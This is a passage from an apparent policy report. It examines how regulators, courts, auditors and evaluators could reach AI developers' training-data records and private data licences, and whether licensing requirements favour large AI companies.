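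The specification gap is clear in the EU, where the summary is supposed to help rights holders enforce their rights, but an author first needs to know whether a particular book is in the data. Finding out takes membership access, which no current transparency law requires. A licence on file can narrow this gap for licensed material if it comes with a full schedule of works and an ingestion record. It doesn't help an author whose book the developer scraped, who is the most likely to need the answer.

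Food labels illustrate the enforcement gap. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed standard nutrition labels in 1973. It shares responsibility for food labelling with the Department of Agriculture, and both have few resources to check labels. When the FDA tested random samples in 1994, 48% of the products had the wrong vitamin A and C content on their labels. Both agencies later gave up verifying labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

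Consumers cannot sue under federal law over a false food label, but competitors can. Such a lawsuit happens only if a competitor believes it has been harmed and can afford to sue. The Supreme Court allowed the juice company POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over a drink that Coca-Cola sold as pomegranate and blueberry, although a jury later found for Coca-Cola.

AB 2013 has the same weakness. It assigns no agency to enforce it, so California's attorney general would probably have to use the state's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private claimants would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is harder than showing that the developer used their work. Shen and colleagues add that a full disclosure could expose a developer to far more expensive copyright claims, which may make it cheaper to break the transparency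 law than to comply.

A licence would help with part of this. The licensor holds its own copy of the contract, so a developer that falsely denied having licensed data would know that the licensor could contradict it. Tax authorities benefit similarly when employers and workers both report the same wages. The developer also has less to fear from disclosing material it paid for. But the licensor can confirm only its own deal. It cannot tell whether the developer's summary omits a pirated library, and a confidentiality clause may prevent it from correcting even a false statement about its own archive.

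The impact gap concerns what happens after a developer publishes accurate information. Home buyers in the United States receive around 50 forms with a federal loan, and Shen and colleagues cite research suggesting that the forms do not curb predatory lending. They also doubt that users can punish bad data practices if every capable model relies on those practices. Companies may adapt to a disclosure rule without improving anything. After a new law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted works protects the company in much the same way.

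A licence influences developers' behaviour more than a published summary does, because a developer that ignores it can lose access to the data or face a claim for damages. Outsiders benefit only if the licensor shares their concerns. Licensing could also give customers a choice, since a business that worries about copyright claims can buy an image generator from Bria instead of one trained on scraped pictures. That business would be relying on the word "licensed", however, and Adobe also presented Firefly as safe when some of its licensed training images had been generated with Midjourney.

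### What aggregate disclosure is good for

Supporters of these laws can reply that summaries are meant for uses other than identifying individual works, and the Commission's notice lists several. Companies that build products on a model can check whether its training data covers the languages they need. Researchers can study the risks of different kinds of data, and users can learn whether a developer trained on their conversations. Even Open Future, which criticises the template as watered down in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, welcomes its coverage of every training stage and its recognition of interests beyond copyright.

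A common form also allows comparisons between companies. Maynard has turned the published summaries into a dataset with one row for each answer (*EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*). The size ranges group very different models together, but he finds that developers' answers about sources differ meaningfully. Shen and colleagues think that journalists, academics and non-profits can make better use of disclosures than ordinary consumers. The Dublin group's grades are an example, and they show that Pleias, a small French developer, completed the form far better than OpenAI.

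Some fields could be useful on their own if developers completed them precisely. An evaluator who knew the last date on which a developer collected data could test the model on questions written after that date, without searching the training set. OpenAI says only that "some data" was collected no later than 6 August 2026, so it may have collected other data later. It gives more useful detail about synthetic data. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated training data for GPT-6 Astra, so a licensor whose archive helped train one of those models has a reason to ask whether its contract also covers GPT-6 Astra.

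Disclosure can also lead to licences. Matulionyte points out that owners need to know whether developers use their work even if they would rather negotiate than sue. The list of scraped domains, which the large developers have left out of the EU form, would help them most, because a publisher could look for its own website and approach the developer with an offer.

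## How regulators and evaluators could reach private contracts

The public summaries that EU law requires do not name licensors. Anyone who wants to know what a data licence allows therefore needs access to the contract or to the records the two companies keep under it. An outsider can try five ways to get it.

| Route | Legal basis | What the outsider can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory request | A statute, such as Article 91 of the AI Act or Article 58 of the GDPR | Contracts, records and written answers | Only the authority that the statute names can use it |
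| Court discovery | Rules of civil procedure | Inspection of data, internal messages, sometimes licences | Somebody has to sue, and the lawyers must keep what they learn secret |
| Contract terms required by law | A statute that binds one of the parties | A standing right to inspect | Scraped data has no contract to put the terms in |
| Confidential filing | A statute or a regulator's order | Records that exist before any dispute | The company writes them |
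| Voluntary release | Consent of the developer, and often of the licensor | Whatever they agree to show | Either can refuse |

### Requests that a company must answer

The EU's AI Office has the most direct power over developers of general-purpose models. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand the technical documentation that developers must keep, which covers where the training data came from and how the developer obtained and selected it. The office can demand any other information it needs to check compliance, and a misleading answer can lead to a fine. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model and its source code. Article 92 does not mention training data, so it is unclear whether the office could use it to search a dataset.

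A developer must comply with a lawful request even if it promised the licensor confidentiality. But Article 91 applies only to the developer, so the office cannot use it to ask a publisher for its agreements with freelance writers, or a data vendor for the instructions it gave its experts. Officials must also protect trade secrets, so an author or a foreign evaluator may never learn what the office finds.

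Under Article 58 of the GDPR, data protection authorities can order any organisation that handles personal data, whether licensor or developer, to provide information, and they can enter its premises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also demand documents from either party. Reddit disclosed in March 2024, shortly before its initial public offering, that the commission was looking into its licensing of users' posts for AI training. The inquiry was confidential, and outsiders heard of it because Reddit had to warn investors.

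### The Italian warning to GEDI

GEDI publishes the Italian newspapers *la Repubblica* and *La Stampa*. In 2024 it announced an agreement with OpenAI. According to teiss, ChatGPT users would see attributed quotations and links under the agreement, and OpenAI could use GEDI's journalism to make its products more accurate.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, then issued a formal warning. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim ruling in GPDP investigation* dates it to 27 November 2024 and gives three grounds. GEDI relied on its "legitimate interest" in sharing the data, which the authority considered an insufficient legal basis for sensitive data. GEDI had not told people enough about the plan, and it gave them no effective way to exercise their rights. According to MLex's *Selling GEDI archive to OpenAI could breach EU law, Italian authority says* (2024), the authority was concerned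 that newspaper archives contain "extremely sensitive personal data". An old trial report that names the people involved would be one example.

The agreement gave the authority an Italian party to address, and DataGuidance's *Italy* lists five GEDI companies that received the warning. It also let the authority act early, because the GDPR allows warnings about processing that a company only intends to carry out. When a developer scrapes an archive instead, a regulator usually finds out afterwards, if at all, and may have to pursue a company in another country.

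The warning did not prohibit the deal, and it could not show what OpenAI would do with the articles. The authority knew whom to ask because GEDI had publicised the agreement. A publisher that saw this might keep its next deal quiet, or conclude that licensing attracts scrutiny that scrapers escape.

In the same month, the Garante decided a separate case against OpenAI. It has since removed that decision from its website. According to a notice on the page for the Italian Data Protection Authority's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a Rome court upheld an appeal against the decision in March 2026. The two cases are too different to prove that regulators do better against licensors, and GEDI had less reason to appeal because a warning carries no fine.

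### What the lawyers suing OpenAI could see

Courts have given outsiders the closest look at a commercial developer's training data. In September 2024, authors including Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay agreed terms with OpenAI for inspecting its training data. They wanted to find out whether their books were in it, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). Futurism reported that OpenAI had never before let an outside party view the data. A magistrate judge in California adopted the terms, under which the lawyers would work in a secure room on a computer with no internet access (Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024)).

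In early 2025 the authors won more access when the court ordered OpenAI to give their lawyers a complete dataset used for GPT-4, known as English Colang, under a new security protocol. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) adds that the court sealed details such as the dataset's size and technical specifications, so the public could not see them.

The rules for a parallel inspection are public. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2024) sets out what lawyers and experts for *The New York Times* and other newspapers suing OpenAI could do. OpenAI had to provide the data as it normally kept it, with a directory and brief descriptions of the layout. The inspectors could search the data, run their own programs on it, and ask for continuous access over several days. They could write down file names, match counts and similar statistics.

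They could not bring phones, cameras or storage devices into the room, except to take their notes away under supervision at the end of the day. They could not copy any training data into those notes. To take a passage out, they had to save it in a special folder and wait up to seven business days for OpenAI to release it or object. The data was marked "attorneys' eyes only", which normally keeps it from the journalists and executives the lawyers work for.

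The order gave the inspectors no independent way to confirm that OpenAI had shown them everything. OpenAI chose which data to show, although the newspapers could ask for more. The order also covered only data, which may not show whether OpenAI scraped or licensed an article.

Microsoft accepted nearly identical terms five months later, but only for data used in post-training, the stages after pre-training. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025), Microsoft maintained that it had taken no part in the other stages. An overseer who inspected only OpenAI could therefore have missed data held by Microsoft.

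The inspection was slow. Dataconomy reports that the newspapers' teams spent more than 150 hours searching in the first half of November 2024, before OpenAI's engineers erased the search results on one of the two machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folders, so the lawyers could not use them to trace where the newspapers' articles had gone. OpenAI disputes this account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, which says that the *Times* had requested the change that caused the loss and was wrongly storing its searches on a temporary drive. According to OpenAI, no actual data was lost, and the lawyers only had to run their searches again.

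A larger dispute is whether the lawyers needed to do these searches at all. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. In July 2026 the newspapers and other publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for such statements. They allege that OpenAI had already searched for their content several times, and that this became clear only when a company witness testified for the second time in April 2026 (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The New York Times (2026), reporting on its own case, notes that the public version of the testimony is largely redacted, so outsiders cannot judge the allegation. Any future inspector would still be wise to ask first what searches the developer has already run.

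The publishers also obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which could show how often the product retrieved or repeated their articles. OpenAI first delivered them with 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation, and the judge called the result unusable. OpenAI produced a less redacted version some weeks later. When a developer prepares the records, an overseer needs both the right to see them and a quick way to challenge how they were prepared.

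### Licences as evidence in court

Authors have sought copies of the licences, with mixed results, mainly because a licence shows that a market for training data exists and what their work might have earned in it. In March 2025 a judge refused to give authors suing OpenAI a copy of a licence between Reuters and Meta, neither of which was a party to the case. Bloomberg Law's *Reuters Blocks Bid for Meta AI Training Agreement in OpenAI Suit* (2025) explains that the authors had not shown a substantial need for it, or why they could not get the information in a less intrusive way, such as from OpenAI or an expert witness.

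Microsoft was not a party to that case either, but it agreed to give the same authors its licences for text training data and its agreements with OpenAI, according to MLex's *Microsoft to submit licensing agreements with OpenAI in US authors' copyright case* (2025). In August 2025, in a lawsuit against the AI developers MosaicML and Databricks, another magistrate judge ordered Microsoft to produce documents about such deals. Mealey's *Magistrate Judge* (2025) reports that the judge considered the documents relevant to whether a market existed and how much the authors had lost.

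So a court may order a company to disclose a licence, but usually to establish its price. A judge has no reason to order a microbiology publisher to disclose a contract just because a biosecurity evaluator would find it useful, and lawyers who receive a contract cannot freely pass it on. Protective orders can be very strict. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), from another group of authors' cases, would let only outside lawyers and three approved experts see source code, and would leave the rules for training data to a separate agreement.

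Legal discovery is better than other routes at revealing data that a developer no longer has. OpenAI deleted two datasets of books in 2022, before it faced any copyright lawsuit over its training. In October 2025 a judge ordered it to hand over internal messages about training, its plans for acquiring more books, and the deletion of material from LibGen, a pirate library (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion*, 2025). An auditor who searched only the current training data in 2025 would have found no sign of the deleted datasets.

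### Inspection rights that the law puts into contracts

Financial supervisors have faced a similar problem. They can inspect a bank, but the bank may run its systems on a technology company's computers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, deals with this partly through the bank's contracts.

Article 30 of DORA lists terms that financial companies must include in their contracts with technology suppliers. Every supplier must agree to cooperate with the financial company's supervisors. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also grant "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" to the financial company, an auditor it appoints, and the supervisor. They may copy relevant documents on site, and no other contract term may obstruct them. If an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's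 other customers, the parties can agree on a different form of assurance. Article 28 requires financial companies to keep a register of these contracts, and supervisors can request the register.

Article 28 of the GDPR governs contracts between a company and a processor, a supplier that handles personal data on the company's behalf. The contract must let the company or its auditor inspect the processor, and must require the processor to delete or return the data when the work ends. The processor must impose the same data protection duties on its subcontractors. The article does not require the parties to grant inspection rights to an authority, because Article 58 already gives authorities their own powers.

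Most data licences fall outside this rule. A developer that trains its own model decides for itself how to use the data, so it is normally not the licensor's processor. A firm that labels users' conversations on a developer's instructions is probably the developer's processor, so the developer should already have the right to audit it.

### A clause for training data

An equivalent clause for data licences could borrow from both laws:

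1. The developer shall keep an ingestion record of every licensed item, including the models and training stages that used it.
2. The licensor shall keep evidence of its right to license the material, including its agreements with the people who made it.
3. The authority, or an auditor it appoints, may inspect both sets of records on ten working days' notice, and may search all of the developer's training data for items that it names.
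4. Neither party may refuse on grounds of confidentiality. The auditor shall report its findings to the authority and shall not reveal prices or data mixtures to anyone else.
5. Each party shall obtain the same rights from any company to which it passes the material.

Banking regulators supervise the customer and reach the supplier through the contract. The AI Act also regulates the customer, in this case the developer, so the first point would mostly add detail to records that the AI Office can already request. The second and fifth would add more, because they would give access to files held by publishers, vendors and subcontractors, which Article 91 does not cover. In GEDI's case, for instance, an auditor could have checked which articles the publisher had the right to license.

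Developers would object that the clause exposes trade secrets. xAI made that argument against California's law, which requires publication, but an auditor under this clause would report in confidence. The OpenAI inspections suggest suitable precautions, such as a locked room, a ban on devices, and notes limited to statistics. Some risk would remain, because an auditor who had seen several developers' data mixtures would know a great deal that each developer would like to learn about the others. The authority would therefore need rules on whom its auditors could work for next.

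Staffing is a harder problem. If an inspection takes two auditors ten working days, inspecting the 99 public deals that Kelly had counted by September 2026 would take 1,980 person-days, or about nine people for a year. If there are another 4,500 private deals, those would take about 400 people for a year. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, so it could inspect only a sample. It would probably choose the contracts that matter most to the question it was investigating, and to do that it would need a list, like the register that DORA requires.

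Foreign suppliers are also hard to reach. DORA reaches them through the bank, since an American cloud company that rejects the clause cannot sell a European bank a critical service. The EU could similarly ban the sale in Europe of models trained on data licensed without the clause. But a newspaper in Ohio might refuse to let a European authority see its files, and a developer could then drop the deal and scrape the articles. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, which could prevent some inspections.

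The main weakness of overseeing training data through licences is that developers can scrape data instead. Every duty attached to licences makes unlicensed data a little more attractive, unless the law requires the same records for licensed and unlicensed data.

### Kochetkov's auditable records

Kochetkov proposes records that would cover both. In an October 2026 study, he examines how copyright governance treats authors, mainly scholarly authors, whose work developers use for training. He divided 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents from 2019 to 2026 into 835 passages and sorted them into eight categories, such as who bears responsibility, what companies must disclose, and whether an institution examines its own assumptions.

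The 835 passages received 1,337 category labels, because one passage could have several. Institutional self-examination was the rarest category, with 5.9% of all labels and 2.1% of those in the American documents. Transparency and traceability provisions were much more common, with about 13% of the labels in the EU documents and 14% in the American ones. But Kochetkov finds that the disclosure duties lack independent verification. The EU's code of practice, for example, provides for complaints but not for outside audits.

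The percentages describe how often a subject comes up in documents that he selected, so they are weak evidence of how well any country protects authors. He also did all the sorting himself, without a second person to check it, although he has published the data. His account of individual cases is more useful here. He is right that the order he discusses in the OpenAI litigation required the disclosure of output logs and not training data, but OpenAI had already agreed to let the newspapers' lawyers inspect training data in 2024.

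Two of Kochetkov's six proposals concern records. Developers would have to keep a record of every work they ingest. A qualified third party would audit this record and report to the supervisory authority, while the public would see only aggregate information. Another proposal would make access to a market depend on evidence of compliance, wherever the training took place. The European Parliament has called for something similar in a resolution that has no legal force.

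A record required by law would cover scraped, purchased and licensed works alike, so a developer could not avoid it by signing fewer licences. Authors would not have to sue to establish that somebody had checked. The proposal does not specify the cost or the auditors' qualifications.

Confidential reporting to regulators already exists in a weaker form. Britain's competition authority requires Google to file compliance reports with detailed metrics about its treatment of publishers, but Kochetkov points out that Google measures these figures itself. France's competition authority went further by relying on an independent monitor to check whether Google keeps its promises to negotiate with publishers over payment. The monitor reported that Google never explained its offers well enough for publishers to understand how it had calculated them.

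The French authority then held that if the monitor cannot verify a promise, it must treat the promise as broken. The same rule would be valuable for training data because, like the presumption in the TRAIN Act, it would make keeping records the safer choice.

### What evaluators would gain

Evaluators who test a model's abilities want to know whether the test questions were in its training data. An ingestion record could partly answer this by date alone, because a source added to the training data before the test existed cannot contain the questions. Evaluators would need to search sources added later.

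Sending secret questions to the developer to check whether its data contains them would leak them. The evaluator could instead send a hash of each run of, say, fifteen words in the questions. The developer would hash its own data the same way and look for matches. It could read the matching passages, which it already had, but could not realistically reconstruct the others. This search would miss reworded or translated questions.

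Suppose a model answers 180 of 300 questions correctly, a score of 60%, and the search finds 30 of the questions in its training data. If the model answered all 30 correctly, it got 150 of the other 270, or about 56%. The evaluator can then report a fairer score without discarding the test. The evaluator cannot make this correction if the developer says only that it "removed test questions".

Contracts with data vendors could reveal whether a developer had paid experts to write hundreds of new problems that closely imitate a well-known test. A search of the training data would not find the test's questions, because none of them is there, yet the model would have had extensive practice for the test. The vendor's instructions to its experts would show that the problems were meant to imitate it. These instructions would also help with a problem set like FrontierMath, where the dispute was over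 whether the developer had used its access to the problems.

For hazardous biology, an evaluator could start with a list of known papers, such as studies that describe how to make a virus spread more easily. The schedule of works in a publisher's licence would show whether the developer had licensed them. The developer's filtering records would show whether it had removed them before training, and its mixture records would show how often any that remained were repeated. If a developer claimed to have filtered out virology but its records showed three passes over a virology journal in mid-training, the evaluator would know to test the model on virology much more thoroughly.

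A clean licence file would not prove that a model is safe, because the file does not cover scraped copies and a model can combine harmless sources into dangerous advice. The evaluator still has to test the model. The records are also hazardous, since a list of everything a developer removed as too dangerous would help someone planning an attack find that material. Few people should see the list, and it should never leave a secure room.

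The EU's AI Office can demand private data contracts for the models it supervises, and it can appoint outside experts. Many other evaluators cannot demand them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, works with developers largely by agreement, and private evaluators depend on whatever access a developer offers.

### The outside auditors promised for the end of 2026

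Voluntary access may soon expand in the United States. Reuters reported in December 2026, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The promise follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

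A developer could show such an auditor its own ingestion records, filtering logs and data mixtures without anyone's permission, unless they reveal something it has promised to keep secret. Whether it could also share its data licences depends on their confidentiality terms. Many contracts let a party share confidential terms with its professional advisers, and an auditor might count as one. Others allow disclosure only when the law requires it. Tempus AI's contract with Pegasos provides for legally required disclosure, but a voluntary promise to the White House doesn't create a legal requirement, so a developer with a similar contract and no exception for advisers would need the licensor's consent.

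The auditor would also be working for the company it audits. Unless the new standards prevent it, the company could define the task narrowly, keep the report private, or exclude training data altogether. An auditor reviewing internal controls might confirm, without reading any contracts, that a developer has a procedure for approving data purchases.

Developers could easily remove one of these obstacles by adding to new licences a sentence that permits confidential disclosure to safety auditors and public authorities. Most licensors would have little reason to object, since the auditor would mainly be checking the developer. Developers would have to amend existing contracts one at a time, though many run for only a few years and will come up for renewal anyway.

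## Whether licensing favours large companies, and what could offset it

Records, audit rights and use restrictions depend on developers signing licences, and licences cost money. Critics object that oversight built on licences would favour developers that can afford many contracts and data owners with enough material to be worth a contract. The groups behind Apertus and Olmo 3, which publish their training data, are far smaller than OpenAI or Google. A rule that drove out small, open developers would leave outsiders with less data to inspect, so the objection matters to overseers as well as to competition authorities.

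### The entrenchment argument

The case that licensing would entrench today's leading developers rests on four premises:

1. Each licence costs money to negotiate, and the cost depends little on the size of the developer.
2. Owners of valuable data charge prices that a small developer cannot pay.
3. Some owners license their data to one developer only, or refuse to license it.
4. Established developers scraped the web before websites and lawmakers began to restrict it, so newcomers would have to pay for what their rivals took for nothing.

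It is hard to dispute that negotiation costs weigh more heavily on small developers. Both sides need lawyers, the licensor has to list and deliver the material, and the developer's engineers have to process it. Most of this work is the same whether the developer has 20 employees or 20,000. Small data owners are also at a disadvantage, because a developer spends about as much effort on a local newspaper as on a national one and gets far fewer articles.

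AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) is an interview with Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many. According to a count he cites, the major AI companies have committed roughly $3 billion to 50-odd publisher deals since 2023, overwhelmingly with a few dozen global brands. He estimates that a mid-size independent publisher could expect low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year at best, and says the AI companies "aren't calling".

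Only a few archives seem to command high prices. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) cites the media writer Brian Morrissey, who suggests that most content is not unique enough to sell for much, since an AI product needs only one good enchilada recipe. Purcell found that the data company Bright Data sells scraped news articles starting at $250 per 100,000, or a quarter of a cent each. At that price, his company's archive of more than 10,000 articles would be worth about $25. Almost any start-up could afford ten million articles for $25,000, but the articles' owners would not be paid and would not have consented to the sale.

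There is less evidence for exclusivity. News Corp has licensed content to both OpenAI and Meta, so neither can have bought exclusive rights to all of it. Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, reports that *The New York Times* has only one AI licence, with Amazon. It covers training as well as the display of summaries and short extracts. The newspaper is suing OpenAI and Perplexity. Tobitt does not suggest that Amazon paid for exclusivity, but a start-up that wants a licence to the *Times* may be unable to get one.

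Established developers have a head start, but its size is uncertain. A crawler that obeys robots.txt can collect less today than in 2022, because many of the largest sites have since blocked AI crawlers. Established developers can also train new models on text that their older models generate. On the other hand, Common Crawl still offers anyone its old copies of the web, and news loses value quickly. Newcomers are probably at a greater disadvantage with books. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books is about 2% of the company's current annualised revenue, but a claim of that size would have bankrupted most start-ups.

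### Requiring licences and requiring records

How much licensing entrenches large developers depends on what the law requires. The law could forbid developers to train on protected works without a licence. A bipartisan US Senate bill, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, comes close to this because it would make AI companies liable unless they obtained explicit consent from rights holders (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026, *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*). Alternatively, the law could let developers decide whether to buy licences and require them only to document the ones they have.

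| Cost to a newcomer | If the law requires licences | If the law requires records of existing licences |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | A contract covering every protected work it trains on | Only for licences it chooses to sign |
| Price | Higher, because the newcomer has no lawful alternative | Almost unchanged |
| Exclusive deals | Can shut it out of the material completely | No worse than now, and a regulator could see them |
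| Rivals' head start | Larger, unless the rule also covers models already trained | Unchanged |
| Record-keeping | Records of every licence | Records of a few licences |

The inspection clause modelled on banking law belongs in the right-hand column. A small developer might need one engineer, at perhaps $200,000 a year, to keep an ingestion record for a few licences. That is a noticeable expense, but the developer could reuse the record-keeping software for its next licence and model.

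Even rules about records can favour large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Websites seem to have dropped small suppliers first. A developer worried about its records might similarly prefer one large aggregator to twenty small publishers.

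Kochetkov's proposed record of every work, licensed or scraped, would not require developers to buy licences. Keeping the record would cost a small developer more than documenting a few contracts, but crawlers already record most of the information needed about each page.

Jurcys and Fenwick report some critics' worry that even this kind of transparency would mostly benefit major rights holders, who could enforce their rights more easily while individual creators remained outside the licensing system. An author who learns that a developer trained on their novel still has to pay a lawyer or find other authors to share the cost.

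### What a large deal would cost a start-up

The figures below illustrate how licensing costs would compare with revenue at Anthropic and at an imaginary start-up that earns $20 million a year. News Corp's licence to OpenAI is reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. Anthropic did not sign that deal. Its securities filing of November 2026 reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The assumed cost of negotiating each licence is $100,000.

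| Expense | Amount | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Share of the start-up's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One licence at News Corp's price | $50 million a year | 0.07% | 250% |
| Negotiating 50 licences | $5 million | 0.007% | 25% |
| One licence that costs the start-up the same share of revenue as Anthropic | $14,700 a year | – | 0.07% |

Asking a start-up for $50 million would be against News Corp's interests. Delivering another copy of an archive costs almost nothing, so a publisher gains from any sale that doesn't reduce what its larger customers pay. It could offer the start-up part of the archive, charge it a share of its revenue, or limit the licence to companies below a certain size.

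The last row shows why this might not happen. If News Corp charged the start-up the same share of revenue as it would charge Anthropic, it would earn $14,700 a year from a contract that cost $100,000 to negotiate. Publishers may therefore not reply to small developers. Lowering the cost of making a contract would help these developers more than a discount would.

Publishers have other reasons to be cautious about licensing to start-ups. A large customer may insist that nobody else gets a better price. A start-up may have weak security, or a competitor of the publisher's best customer may buy the start-up and its data. Large developers can also pay partly in kind, while start-ups have nothing similar to offer. AdNews reports that OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for its technology, which cost OpenAI less than their face value.

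### Evidence from deals, start-ups and researchers

The known deals fit the argument that licensing entrenches large companies. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Perplexity account for more than 40% of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues compiled. The British government's economic impact assessment, which accompanied its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, found that most reported deals were between large rights holders and large developers.

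This evidence is weaker than it looks, because public lists of deals over-represent large companies. Jurcys and Fenwick count about 280 licensing deals as of April 2026, roughly three times as many as Kelly had counted in June, so the total depends heavily on who is counting. The concentration could also be due to computing power, since training an advanced model requires so much of it that few companies would train one even if all data were free.

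In its May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office saw voluntary collective licensing as a way to include owners whose works are worth too little to license individually. It preferred to let the market develop before the government intervened.

There is little direct evidence about start-ups. Nobody seems to have measured how many a licensing requirement would keep out of the market, probably because no large jurisdiction has clearly imposed one. The most telling statement comes from an investor in the music generator Suno, whom Jurcys and Fenwick quote as saying he "probably wouldn't have invested in it" if Suno had begun with deals with record labels. He thought the company needed to make its product without constraints.

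Suno and its rival Udio first trained on copyrighted music, and later settled with owners such as Warner and signed licences. By then they had products and investors' money. A strict licensing rule would prevent the next music start-up from doing the same, and it would have to persuade the labels before it had anything to show them. The labels would reply that nobody should be able to build a company this way.

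Licensing could affect academic researchers less if lawmakers exempted them. Kochetkov notes that research organisations in the EU may copy works for text and data mining in scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Unlike commercial developers, they do not have to respect an owner's opt-out. But a university may still have to pay for a subscription to get lawful access.

Developers of open models face a different obstacle, because anyone can download their models. A licensor may want its licence to expire after three years or to apply to one model only, but a developer that has released its model's parameters cannot guarantee either limit. Some licensors would therefore refuse such a developer at any price.

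Licensing can also help newcomers. A start-up cannot lawfully scrape paywalled articles, and many publishers block its crawler, but a licence can give it the articles and a reliable way to receive them. Perplexity, for example, licensed material from *USA Today* and more than 200 local newspapers through a single agreement with their owner, Gannett. Perplexity is well funded, so this does not show that a start-up with ten employees could do the same.

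Smaller buyers often turn to resellers of scraped pages, such as Exa and Parallel. Pachal cites an estimate that this market is worth about $1 billion, with advertising agencies, investment firms and even publishers among the customers. Newcomers would lose this cheap supply if a law required licences from the pages' owners, but they could keep buying if it only required them to record where the material came from.

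### Google and the British and French authorities

Publishers depend on Google's search engine for readers, which gives Google an advantage that start-ups cannot buy. Publishers let its crawler in, and Google could then use the same pages in its AI products. A publisher could block a start-up's crawler and ask for payment, but it had far less power to refuse Google. Fair licensing terms for everyone would reduce this advantage.

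In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set binding rules for the company. The CMA's decision of 3 June 2026, *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, requires Google to let publishers keep pages collected for search out of its AI products. Google already let publishers opt out of training for AI products outside search. The requirement also covers grounding (basing an AI answer on retrieved pages) and the fine-tuning of models used in search. Google may not push a publisher down its ordinary search results for opting out.

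Google must also credit publishers clearly in AI search answers and tell them how users engage with their content there. According to the CMA's guide *Publisher conduct requirement* (August 2026), Google had until 3 December to comply, and three more months to offer the opt-out for individual pages.

The CMA hopes that publishers will be able to negotiate better deals with Google, and that Google's competitors will be able to compete on more equal terms. It plans to watch for new deals as a sign that the rule is working. But the rule doesn't require Google to pay anyone, a limit that Steptoe's *The tiger awakes* calls critical. In January the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) said the authority would wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding whether to take action on fair terms for publishers' content. In June it added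 that it could bring further work forward if necessary.

Academics at KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, doubt that Britain's rules will do much for newcomers to search. KGI's *Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) predicted that the whole package would change market shares only marginally, but supported the publisher rule as a way to limit the harm that Google's market power does to publishers.

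The CMA's reasoning lends some support to the entrenchment argument, because it relies partly on two advantages that a start-up lacks. The CMA expected Google's AI products to suffer little if publishers withdrew their content, partly because Google already has a large index and can pay for what it needs.

The reporting requirements may be the most useful part for an overseer of training data. Google must report to the CMA every six months in the first year and then annually. It must include data on how publishers use each control and explain how it has avoided bypassing opt-outs by acquiring the same content elsewhere. Scraped duplicates can undermine an opt-out just as they undermine a licence. The CMA will receive detailed figures in confidence and expects Google to publish a summary. The CMA decided not to require an independent expert to report on compliance at the start, but it can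 commission one later.

France acted earlier, fining Google €250 million in March 2024, as the Autorité de la concurrence announced in *Related rights*. Google had broken several binding commitments it made in 2022 about how it would negotiate with news publishers, who have a right in EU law to payment when platforms reuse their articles. It had used publishers' content in its chatbot Bard, now Gemini, without telling them. It had also given them no technical way to refuse this use without affecting how their content appeared on other Google services, which made it harder for them to negotiate payment.

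According to the Autorité de la concurrence, most of Google's contracts with publishers also lacked all or part of a promised term on updating payments. Google did not contest the facts. The authority could discover the omission only by reading the contracts, so the case shows that a competition regulator can inspect private licences without a law on AI.

In July 2026 the authority ordered Meta to draw up a payment plan and resume negotiations with the media. A French publishers' association then asked it to impose similar duties on Google over the AI summaries in its search results (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). According to Journal du Net's *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse* (2026), the complaint represented nearly 300 titles, and Google responded that it had already changed how it pays the press. In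 October a coalition of French publishers also complained to the European Commission (Burnod, 2026, *Google AI Overview*).

These cases concern a dominant company's power over publishers. They could make Google pay for content that its competitors already have to buy, but they do not give start-ups a right to buy content.

### Collective licences

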